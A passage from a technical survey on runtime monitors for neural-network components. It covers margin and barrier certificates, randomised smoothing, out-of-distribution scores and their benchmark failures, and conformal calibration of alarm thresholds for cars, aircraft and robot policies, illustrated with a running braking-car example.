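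Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. An engineer therefore has to choose between verified code that ignores the network's rounding and unverified code that accounts for it. The theory also assumes that the processor rounds each operation in the standard way, but some machine-learning software and specialised chips do not. With 16-bit numbers, the corrected test certifies nothing.

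### Verifying the states just ahead

The margin test checks a single answer, but a moving system's safety depends on the states it reaches next. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* applies per-input verification to this problem, starting from a barrier function B that assigns a number to each state. B must be at least zero in all starting states and negative in all unsafe ones, and the system's motion must never take it from nonnegative to negative. If all three conditions hold, the system never becomes unsafe. For the car, B = d − v²/10 is such a function under full braking, because the braking keeps B constant.

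When B is itself a neural network, someone has to prove these conditions, and the cost of doing so for all states can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The monitor checks them only where the system could go soon. At each step it

1. computes a set that contains every state reachable within a chosen time, using a model of the motion and limits on the control inputs;
2. stops if this set contains no unsafe state;
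3. otherwise searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B = 0;
4. checks the conditions around that point, in the region where the same units of the network stay active and B is therefore linear;
5. continues with neighbouring regions inside the reachable set, and triggers the fallback if a condition fails.

The monitor can work without information about the controller's internals, but it must look far enough ahead to leave time for the fallback. If the car travels at 10 m/s, the fallback needs 2 s to stop it. Each check starts at one observation and must finish by the next, 0.1 s later. Its result must then stay valid for another 0.1 s, until a new one arrives, so the monitor has to look 2.2 s ahead.

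The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another while staying inside a permitted corridor. The state has three position and three velocity coordinates, and the control period is 0.1 s. They ran 323 simulations from random starting states for each barrier network. Two small networks had passed full verification, and the monitor raised no alarm for either. A 16-layer network had failed full verification, and the monitor found violations in 5 runs with a 4 s lookahead and in 181 with a 20 s lookahead. It also found violations in an eight-layer network for which full verification had produced no result in two hours.

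These alarms show that a proof condition fails somewhere in the reachable set, not that the satellite was about to leave the corridor. Looking further ahead adds states to this set that the satellite may never visit, which helps explain why the number of alarms rises so steeply. A designer who wants more time for the fallback has to accept more alarms.

The average time per step stayed below 16 ms, but the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, which an average cannot establish. The researchers warn that checks may take longer near the edge of the region where B is at least zero, because more pieces of the network need verification there. A late alarm would also do the most harm near that edge.

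### Certificates that hold on average

Randomised smoothing is another certification method for large image classifiers. A program adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the classifier on each and takes the majority answer. A small perturbation can shift the share of votes only by a limited amount, so a large enough majority proves that no perturbation within ε can change the answer. The proof has a small chance of error, because the program estimates the shares from a sample. The method needs no access to the weights, but *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) puts the usual number of network runs at about 2,000 per image. At ten images a second, each run can take at most 50 µs if the runs happen one after another.

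Their alternative, ProxC, replaces most of these runs with a proxy, a single noisy run that approves the answer if its score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 calibration images. They then choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the images that the full certificate rejected. The guarantee is that, on average over future inputs, at most a share α will have an answer that a perturbation has changed and still gain approval. In the experiments α is 5%. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the results at ε = 0.14 were:

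| | Full certificate | Proxy alone | Proxy, then full certificate if the proxy rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images approved | 70.06% | 56.11% | 72.35% |
| Network runs per image, including the answer itself | 2,000 | 51 | 829 |
| Guarantee | For each image | On average | On average |

The combined method approves 2.29 percentage points more of the images than the full certificate does. The extra images are ones that the proxy approves and the full certificate would have rejected.

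The 5% limit applies to all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of the images, as many as 9% of its approvals could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The errors can also concentrate in one class of object, because the guarantee averages over classes. The guarantee requires the calibration images and the future images to be exchangeable before any perturbation, so it no longer holds if the kind of scene changes. The margin test and the full smoothing certificate have none of these limits, because their proofs do not depend on where the input came from.

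The proxy also becomes less useful as ε grows. To allow for perturbations, the calibration has to aim for a stricter level than 5%. In the basic version, the paper's formula gives 2.7% at ε = 0.14 and about 0.08% at ε = 0.75. The calibration rule counts one extra error as a precaution, which amounts to 0.2% with 500 images. This exceeds the level required at ε = 0.75, so the proxy has to reject everything there.

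Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend ProxC for uses that tolerate a limited error rate, such as auditing datasets or deciding when to run a computationally heavy certificate. Their combined method runs the full certificate on the images the proxy rejects, which raises the number of approvals but does not catch images the proxy wrongly approves. A safety check that needs a guarantee for each input would have to run the full certificate on the images the proxy approves, and would lose most of the computation that the proxy saves.

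## Novelty scores and what they measure

For a network that reads camera images, the certificates described so far show that an answer is stable, not that it is right. A proof of correctness would need a formal statement of what counts as correct, and nobody can write a formula over a million pixel values that is true exactly when an image shows a pedestrian. Network size is another obstacle, and Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, call verification "essentially infeasible" for practical networks. This is slightly too strong, because randomised smoothing can produce certificates for large networks, but a certificate for slight noise on a picture of a traffic sign does not cover a billboard with an elephant, another of their examples.

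Engineers therefore often use a novelty score s(x) instead of a membership test. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Most of the scores below are "post-hoc", which *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) defines as requiring no retraining of the network and no OOD samples for calibration.

### Families of score

A classifier's class scores f₁, …, f_K already give a rough signal. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the confidence:

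confidence(x) = max_k exp(f_k) / Σ_c exp(f_c).

The energy score uses the total instead, with a constant T that the designer chooses:

energy(x) = T · log Σ_c exp(f_c / T).

Confidence and the energy score both tend to be high for familiar inputs, so the negative of either can serve as a novelty score. The image from the margin test had class scores of 4.1, 2.6 and 0.5, which give a confidence of 0.80 and, with T = 1, an energy score of 4.32. If all three class scores were lower by 3, the energy score would drop to 1.32 but the confidence would still be 0.80, because confidence depends only on the differences between class scores, while the energy score also depends on their overall level.

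Distance scores use the last hidden layer, whose outputs form a feature vector e(x). The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

s(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data and Σ is the covariance matrix. A deviation of 2 in a direction with variance 4 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the score, while the same deviation in a direction with variance 0.25 adds 16. A simpler score, the nearest-neighbour score, is the distance from e(x) to the k-th closest training feature vector, and the program has to keep the training feature vectors in memory to compute it.

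A density score is s(x) = −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of the training data as estimated by a separate model. A reconstruction score is ‖x − r(x)‖², where r(x) is the output of a model that compresses x into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. This score relies on the assumption that the model rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that density methods can take more computation than confidence scores and often perform worse.

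These models usually learn without class labels, which can leave them unable to detect some kinds of novelty. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of learning methods, detection fails if the learning objective is statistically independent of the labels that define what is familiar. For example, a model that had learned only colours could not detect a new shape in familiar colours.

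### Boxes around training activations

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, proposed a monitor that looks much like the lookup in stored verified regions. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training data and record the activations of a chosen layer for every correctly classified input.
2. Group the recorded vectors of each class into clusters.
3. Store the smallest box around each cluster.
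4. In operation, accept an input if its activations lie in one of the boxes for the class that the network predicts.

In the worked example, the five training inputs of one class produce activations between 0 and 0.04 in one unit and between 0.27 and 0.39 in the other, so the test for this class takes four comparisons. For real image classifiers, the monitor took 0.2 to 0.7 ms per image on a laptop. An earlier design, which stores on-off patterns of units instead of boxes, ran out of memory on a layer with 84 units.

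This monitor decides exactly whether an input is in the set it accepts, just as the twelve comparisons decide exactly whether an input is in the car's verified region. But a proof program established a property on the car's boxes, whereas the monitor's boxes only record where the training data fell. Henzinger and colleagues note that an input whose vector lies inside a box does not necessarily belong to that box's class.

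In the car example, B can differ greatly from a verified region. Suppose the monitor watches the inputs directly, and the training drives include gaps from 12 to 80 m and speeds from 3 to 24 m/s. The smallest box around these inputs contains the reading at 51 m and 22 m/s, where the network speeds up and causes a collision. It also contains a gap of 12 m at 24 m/s, although the fallback would need 57.6 m to stop and perhaps no drive included such a state. Clustering can remove empty corners like this one, but it can't exclude the first reading, because that reading is common in the training data.

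The monitor is guaranteed never to reject an input used to build it. Cheng's *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* extends this guarantee to slightly perturbed versions of those inputs by computing a sound worst-case estimate of the activations before building the monitor. This reduces false alarms, but the proof covers only the monitor and does not verify the network's answers.

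A proof program could try to show that every activation vector in a box B leads to an output that satisfies a property P. If the proof succeeded, B would be a verified region for P. But this works only for properties of the output, which a program can often check directly.

### Uncertainty and distance are not novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better tuning cannot fix the popular scores. Low confidence means the known classes are hard to tell apart for this input, and a large feature distance means the input produces unusual features. Neither is the same as coming from a different distribution. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs learns whatever features separate the two, and an aeroplane may share some of them.

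Their experiments use two measures, AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. This is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, with both errors defined by whether an input is novel, not by whether it lies outside V.

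Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. Networks tend to give these photographs low confidence, even though they are familiar by definition. Li and colleagues compared them with images from classes outside ImageNet's list and found an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also make the opposite error. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Across 14 image networks and three sets of novel images, softmax confidence had an average miss rate of 66.5%. For a language model that classifies pairs of sentences, four such scores had miss rates between 83% and 96%.

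Feature distance can fail just as badly. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 0.537. For larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, an advantage no real detector has. It still could not separate all of them. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better.

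Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the feature directions that worked best for a given set of novel images raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer cannot choose them without knowing what kind of novel inputs the component will see.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

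- **Scale** helped. On the images from outside ImageNet's classes, the miss rate of softmax confidence was 83% for a small network and 56% for a very large one with internet-scale pretraining. The best confidence-type score for the large network still missed 45%. Pretraining can also help simply because it includes the supposedly novel classes, as it did for some of the networks.
- **Ensembles** use disagreement between several networks as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulates, although novel inputs remain just as novel. They tested this with a probabilistic last layer, not an ensemble, and detection did get worse with more data. The case against ensembles themselves therefore rests mostly on the argument.
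- **Outlier exposure** trains the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on a collection of novel images. It improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, and it cut accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.
- **An extra "other" class** worked only for novel inputs similar to the training examples of that class. With cups and skyscrapers as examples, the network recognised bottles and cans as novel but not hamsters and mice.

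Density models measure novelty without using class labels, but the density p(x) alone does not determine whether x is more likely under some other distribution. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and novel ones a normal distribution around 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives the familiar value −2 and the novel value 2 the same score. A wrong model, centred far to the left of both groups, ranks them better because its density falls steadily towards the novel values. Li and colleagues found the same effect with ImageNet features, where making the density model fit worse improved detection.

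They conclude that researchers should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. *GradPCA* (2025) disputes this target because what matters in practice is whether the network can label the input reliably. Comparing likelihoods could reject an ordinary input merely because it is more common in the other distribution. Neither target shows whether the input lies in V.

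### Recent benchmark results

Benchmarks distinguish "near" novelty, such as new classes that resemble the old ones, from "far" novelty, such as handwritten digits shown to a network for photographs. The difference matters more than the choice of score. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports these miss rates at 5% false alarms for a detector built on a model of images and text:

| Familiar images | Near novelty | Far novelty |
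|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.3% (CIFAR-100, similar photographs of other classes) | 0.00% (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% (CIFAR-10) | 0.01% (handwritten digits) |
| ImageNet | 60.9% (NINCO, a hand-picked set of difficult images) | 18.2% (textures) |

The contrast in the last row partly results from how the datasets are grouped. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the standard benchmark for ImageNet sorts datasets into near and far by how hard they are to detect, not strictly by meaning.

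*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark drawn from ImageNet's own validation images, is harder still. The researchers tried 21 post-hoc scores, and the best combination of network and score missed 64.4% of the novel images. With the best score chosen afterwards for each dataset, one network missed an average of 21.2% on other datasets and 65.0% on this one. An engineer has to choose the score beforehand, so should expect to miss more.

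Faults in the test data can make such figures too high or too low. When the same researchers cleaned 11 older datasets, the average miss rate fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, so faults in the datasets had caused nearly half of the apparent misses. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a different fault. If evaluators relabel a class from the training data as novel, the result reflects this contamination and not the quality of the detector.

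No family of scores is best on every benchmark. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a Mahalanobis-type score was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) turns boxes into a graded score. Among distance methods, that score came second to a Mahalanobis-type score for near novelty on ImageNet but ranked lower on two smaller collections. Older results varied even more. In 2024, Azeem and colleagues compared 19 monitors on a digit classifier. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.89 on noisy images but 0 on images with inverted colours, because it rated practically every inverted digit as more familiar than the normal ones.

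### What a detector can learn from familiar data

A benchmark covers only the novel images that someone collected. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study whether a detector can have a guarantee for novel inputs that nobody has specified. The learner receives samples only from the familiar distribution, but in operation an unknown share π of the inputs comes from a novel distribution. They call detection learnable for a collection of pairs of familiar and novel distributions if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair.

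No check can separate familiar from novel inputs perfectly if their distributions overlap. Suppose familiar speeds are spread evenly over 0 to 20 m/s and novel ones over 15 to 25 m/s, and let π be the fraction of all inputs that are novel. A check that accepts everything between 15 and 20 m/s misses half of the novel inputs, so its total error is 0.5π. A check that rejects everything in that range raises false alarms on a quarter of the familiar inputs, so its total error is 0.25(1 − π). Rejecting is therefore better only if more than a third of all inputs are novel. The learning algorithm is given neither π nor the location of the overlap, so it cannot reliably pick the better option. Fang and colleagues prove that no useful class of detectors is learnable if every pair of distributions is possible. For neural-network detectors with a single familiar class, one overlapping pair among the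 possible pairs is enough to prevent learning when π can take any value.

Even without overlap, a finite sample leaves gaps that could contain either familiar or novel inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no rule can then guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π) for every pair. If one input in 1,000 is novel, this limit is 0.0999%, while a check that accepts everything is wrong 0.1% of the time. Any stronger guarantee requires further assumptions:

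| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable with enough data? | Sufficient sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Novel inputs are more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The density of familiar or of novel inputs varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
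| Familiar inputs occupy a convex region in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same, and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

For the second row, the learner uses a nearest-neighbour score and accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training sample. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as samples fill the familiar region. For the car, cells of 1 m by 1 m/s would divide the range of gaps and speeds into 3,625 pieces, which training data could plausibly cover. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input variables, so this approach is impractical for raw images unless the familiar images occupy a very small part of the space.

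Using features instead of pixels reduces the number of dimensions but can remove the separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Dogs and cats look different in photographs, yet their features overlapped in the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Reducing the input to a single score loses still more information. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that, if different inputs can share the same score, other distributions exist that match the familiar one in how often each score occurs and differ only in which inputs produce it. No threshold on the score can tell these distributions from the familiar one. The proof does not show that a camera is likely to encounter them.

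### When novel inputs are rare

Even a detector far better than those in the benchmarks would raise mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare. Suppose it detects 95% of novel inputs, raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is novel. A million inputs then divide as follows:

| | Novel | Familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 49,950 |
| No alarm | 50 | 949,050 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, about 2%, are real. At ten readings a second, the car would get roughly 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds on average. With the lowest miss rate on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, 64.4%, about 0.7% of the alarms would be real. For half of them to be real at 95% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Moving the threshold to lower the false-alarm rate also increases misses.

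The detector in this example makes the accepted inputs safer in one respect, by reducing the share of novel ones from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. But it also sends 5% of all inputs to the fallback, and nearly all of those are familiar. That may be tolerable if the fallback only slows a warehouse robot, but not if every alarm makes a car brake hard.

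## Setting the alarm threshold with conformal calibration

The 5% false-alarm rate in the last example depends on where the designer sets the threshold for the novelty score. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from a sample of familiar inputs. It limits the average false-alarm rate for any distribution of scores, if the sample and the later inputs are exchangeable. Here a false alarm is any alarm on an input from the same source as the sample, even if that input lies outside the verified region V.

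### The conformal p-value

Suppose engineers set aside n familiar inputs that played no part in training the network or the score, and compute their novelty scores. When a new input arrives with score s, the program computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p ≤ α. A small p-value means that few of the calibration inputs looked as unusual as the new one.

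The proof uses only ranks. Exchangeability means that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to be the highest, the second highest and so on down to the lowest. If no two scores are equal, p is equally likely to take each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1. Of these values, ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ are at most α, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so

P(alarm) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α.

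Equal scores can only raise p, so the limit still holds.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, p has 100 possible values, and five of them cause an alarm. The program therefore raises an alarm if the new score exceeds the fifth-highest calibration score, which happens for 5% of familiar inputs on average.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new score, and omitting it breaks the guarantee for small samples. With ten calibration scores, a familiar input scores higher than all of them in one case out of 11. Without the 1, its p-value would be 0, and the program would raise false alarms 9% of the time however small α was. With the 1, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a program with too few calibration scores can never raise an alarm. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 scores, and a limit of 0.1%, roughly what the earlier example needed for half of the alarms to be real, requires at least 999.

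### The rate for one calibration set

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. But they collect one set and use its threshold for a long time, and the false-alarm rate for that threshold can be above or below 5%.

Suppose the scores are independent and continuous. For each calibration score, consider the share of all familiar inputs that score higher. These shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate for this calibration set is the share for the fifth-highest score, which is the fifth-smallest of the 99 shares. For it to equal x, four of the other shares must lie below x and 94 above, so its density is proportional to x⁴(1 − x)⁹⁴. The false-alarm rate therefore has a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with mean 5/100 and variance 5 × 95 / (100² × 101), which gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points.

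| Calibration scores | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Rate that one calibration set in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 4.8 | 14.6% |
| 99 | 5% | 2.2 | 9.0% |
| 999 | 5% | 0.7 | 6.2% |

With 99 scores, about 44% of calibration sets give a false-alarm rate above 5%. For the car, a rate of 9% would mean 3,240 false alarms an hour, instead of 1,800 at 5%.

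The basic guarantee is marginal, meaning that it limits the false-alarm rate on average over calibration sets. A calibration-conditional guarantee is stronger because it limits the rate for the set in use, with a stated confidence. Engineers with 99 calibration scores can be at least 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 5% if they use the second-highest score as the threshold instead of the fifth-highest. The chance that the rate exceeds 5% is then 3.9%. The average rate drops to 2%, but misses increase. With fewer than 59 calibration scores, even the highest score is too low a threshold for this guarantee.

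### Misses and the flight-test monitor

Neither guarantee limits how many novel inputs the program misses, which depends on how well the score separates them from familiar ones. Suppose the program ignores the input and draws its score at random between 0 and 1. The calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, so the proof applies and the false-alarm rate is 5%. But the program also misses 95% of novel inputs.

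Engineers can instead limit missed alarms by calibrating on cases that should cause an alarm. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, did this for test pilots flying an aircraft whose exact dynamics are still uncertain. Their simulated pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor has to warn the pilot at least 0.25 s before that happens.

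The researchers drew aircraft parameters at random and simulated flights until they had 50 unsafe ones. The monitor uses the last three measurements to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 s ahead. It then compares this prediction's distance to the nearest unsafe example with its distance to the nearest safe one. Calibration sets the threshold so that, on average, the monitor misses at most a chosen share ε of unsafe flights.

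Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested on 500 flights. Their monitor's average miss rate stayed below ε. They also calibrated four alternative scores in the same way, with the same theoretical limit on misses. Their own score raised fewer false alarms on safe flights than three of the alternatives. The fourth, which used the predicted sideways acceleration directly, raised fewer still, but it requires engineers to know the safety limit as a formula.

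In the simulation, the calibration and test flights are exchangeable because their parameters come from the same random source. For a real aircraft, exchangeability is an assumption that depends on how well the engineers chose the range of parameters. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible aircraft. In the researchers' model, a given aircraft always responds to the manoeuvre in the same way, so the monitor either always catches the danger on that aircraft or always misses it.

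### From single readings to whole drives

The flight-test monitor checks repeatedly, which can only reduce its misses, because one early alert is enough. Repeated checks have the opposite effect on false alarms. If each of the car's readings has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a minute, or 600 readings, is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

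Consecutive real readings are similar, so false alarms tend to cluster and the true figure may be lower. But the 1% guarantee does not rule out a false alarm on every drive. Engineers could divide a 5% false-alarm limit for the whole minute equally among its 600 readings. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 1/12,000 per reading and requires at least 11,999 calibration scores. They cannot get these scores by recording 20 drives of 600 readings each, because readings from the same drive are not independent.

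Cai and Koutsoukos dealt with this in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) by combining several p-values before raising an alarm. They tested their monitor on a simulated emergency-braking system that estimates the distance to a stationary car from camera images, and calibrated it on 2,040 images with little or no rain. One version of the monitor generates 5 to 20 variants of each image and computes a p-value for each, while the other uses the p-values of the last 5 to 20 images. Both versions multiply the evidence from these p-values to get a martingale, which grows when many of them are small.

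The monitor raised at most two false alarms in 108 ordinary episodes and detected all 92 episodes with heavier rain. These measured results are good, but they come with no guarantee. The researchers chose the final alarm thresholds by searching for settings with a short detection delay, not by setting ε. They also concede that successive images are correlated, so the p-values in the second version need not be independent or uniform. The first version has a similar weakness, because all its variants come from one image. In one ordinary episode, the p-values dropped because the monitor's model reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly. The calibration images and the ordinary test images came from the same simulator with similar amounts of rain, so single images were roughly exchangeable, but images within an episode were not.

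A more direct solution is to treat a whole drive as one data point and give it one score. The scores usually follow a pattern over time, for example rising as the car approaches the obstacle, so the threshold should follow the same pattern. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use such a time-varying band to monitor robot arms. For the car, the method works as follows:

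1. Collect successful drives and split them at random into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the average score μₜ and a measure of its spread σₜ at each time t.
3. For each drive in the second group, find the largest value of (sₜ − μₜ)/σₜ over the whole drive.
4. Choose h from these largest values as for single scores. With 99 drives and α = 0.05, h is the fifth-highest.
5. In operation, raise an alarm as soon as sₜ exceeds μₜ + hσₜ.

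A drive causes an alarm if and only if its largest value exceeds the threshold h, so each drive counts as one comparison, however many readings it contains. If past and future drives are exchangeable, at most 5% of successful drives will cause a false alarm on average. The drives used to set h have to be separate from those used to shape the band, because the band fits the drives that shaped it better than it fits new ones.

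Suppose the score averages 2 with a spread of 0.5 at the start of a drive, and 6 with a spread of 1 near the obstacle. If h = 3, the threshold is 3.5 at the start and 9 near the obstacle. A constant threshold would have to be close to 9 to avoid false alarms near the obstacle, so a score of 5 at the start, six spreads above average, would not raise an alarm.

### Monitors for robot policies

A robot policy is a learned program that chooses a robot's actions from its camera images and other measurements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called STAC, which first appeared in 2024. The policy typically plans 16 actions, carries out eight and then plans again. STAC measures how much successive plans disagree where they overlap, and adds up the disagreement over the run. This sum never falls, so its final value is also its highest. A threshold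 set from the final values of successful runs therefore limits false alarms over the whole run, and STAC needs no band.

Agia calibrated STAC on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real robot that pushes a chair. The target false alarm rate was 5%, but calibrating on ten runs can't guarantee a rate below 1/11, or about 9%. On the real robot, STAC detected eight of ten failures and raised a false alarm in one of ten successful runs, which are too few to show whether the false alarm rate was near 5%.

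In a simulated task where two robots close a box, Agia calibrated several scores on successful runs with ordinary boxes and then changed the size of the box, which broke exchangeability. The robots still succeeded in 41% of the runs with resized boxes, and an alarm during any of those successful runs counts as false.

| Score | False alarms, ordinary boxes | False alarms, resized boxes |
|---|---|---|
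| STAC | 6% | 7% |
| Distance between image features, from the policy's own encoder | 2% | 100% |
| Distance between image features, from either of two pretrained networks | 5% | 100% |

All the scores had false-alarm rates close to the 5% target for ordinary boxes. With resized boxes the guarantee no longer applied, and the false-alarm rate depended on the score. The feature distances reacted to the unfamiliar appearance of the box, whereas STAC reacted only to disagreement between plans. But in another task, where the robots have to cover an object, STAC detected only 12% of failures and raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs. The policy often failed there while its plans stayed consistent, for instance by putting the cover in the wrong place.

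The guarantee also depends on the choice of calibration runs. Agia removed successful runs with unacceptable behaviour, such as jittery movement, so the guarantee covers only runs that would pass the same selection. In another experiment, Agia calibrated on the human demonstrations used to train the policy, so no new runs had to be collected. The false-alarm rate rose significantly because the policy's small errors lead the robot into states absent from the demonstrations.

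Park and colleagues trained a score on the policy's internal activations from both successful and failed runs. They compared three kinds of threshold for two policies, OpenVLA and π₀, on tasks in the monitor's training data and on new tasks. The figures are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Threshold | OpenVLA, known tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π₀, known tasks | π₀, new tasks |
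|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5, no calibration | 0.859 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.707 |
| Constant, from conformal calibration | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.729 | 0.703 |
| Time-varying band | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.885 | 0.892 |

The band made a large difference for π₀ and almost none for OpenVLA. Each figure is an average over only three random splits of the tasks, and for π₀ the first two thresholds varied by about 0.1 between splits. The calibrated results also average over α = 15%, 20% and 25%, so the monitor may interrupt up to a quarter of successful runs, which may be acceptable for a robot that sorts groceries.

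The calibration sets are small. For known tasks, they contain 35 runs in simulation and 12 on a real robot, and the method uses only the successful ones. It sets the width of the band from 70% of these, which is at most 24 runs in simulation and 8 on the robot. With 24 runs and α = 20%, the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With 8 runs, the method cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 11%.

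For known tasks, the calibration and test runs are exchangeable because they come from a random split of runs on the same tasks. For new tasks, the researchers calibrate on the known ones and say that exchangeability holds only "approximately". They support this by showing that the scores of successful runs follow similar curves on known and new tasks. Other scores may not show this similarity. With the same kind of calibration, the balanced accuracy of a Mahalanobis score for OpenVLA fell from 0.670 on known tasks to 0.513 on new ones, which is close to guessing.

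*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) builds a similar band for a score that tracks how objects move relative to one another. It sets h without the small-sample correction and warns that α is therefore only indicative. With 20 calibration runs and α = 5%, for example, the uncorrected rule picks the second-highest value, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected rule picks the highest value, which gives 4.8%.

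The reported measurements do not show how well the limit holds. At α = 5%, the monitor flagged 0.2% to 3% of the time steps in normal operation, but α is meant to limit the share of whole runs with an alarm. One flagged step in a 600-step run barely changes the share of flagged steps, yet the whole run counts as a false alarm. The main detection results also average over values of α from 80% to 95%, which are of little use because they allow false alarms in most normal runs. The better of the two scores, however, worked best with α between 5% and 15%.

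Rolland and colleagues calibrated on expert demonstrations that they had not used to build the score. These demonstrations are exchangeable with further ones by the same experts, but not with runs in which a learned policy controls the robot. Agia's experiment suggests that such runs would cause more false alarms than α allows. To restore the guarantee, engineers would have to calibrate on successful runs of the policy itself and recalibrate whenever they retrain it.

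## Familiar inputs that lie outside every verified region

Conformal calibration limits how often a novelty check rejects familiar inputs. But a familiar input can lie outside the verified region V, and a novel one can lie inside it. Suppose again that the car's training drives include gaps from 12 to 80 m and speeds from 3 to 24 m/s. Each combination then has an example:

| | Inside V | Outside V |
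|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60 m, 18 m/s. Both checks accept it. | 51 m, 22 m/s. The novelty check accepts it, but the membership test rejects it. |
| Novel | 20 m, 1 m/s. The novelty check rejects it, but the membership test accepts it. | 200 m, 15 m/s. Both checks reject it. |

In the table, both checks are assumed to work perfectly, yet the novelty check still accepts the reading at 51 m and 22 m/s, where the network causes a collision. A better novelty score cannot prevent this miss, because the input is familiar.

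### Why a familiar input may lack a proof

Familiar inputs can lie outside V for three reasons, each with its own remedy:

| Cause | Example | What the verification records show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof program reached no answer | 35 m, 17 m/s: the network brakes well, but no proof covers this state | A timeout, or "unknown" from a method that is too coarse | More computing time, smaller regions or an exact method |
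| Nobody stated a property | 75 m, 4 m/s: the fallback needs only 1.6 m to stop, so a rule against speeding up would be wrong here | No proof attempt | A suitable property, if anyone can write one |
| The network breaks the property | 51 m, 22 m/s: the network speeds up when it should not | A counterexample | Retraining, or leaving the region to the fallback |

At runtime, a lookup shows only that the input is outside every verified region. Engineers who want to know why have to store the reason with each unverified region beforehand.

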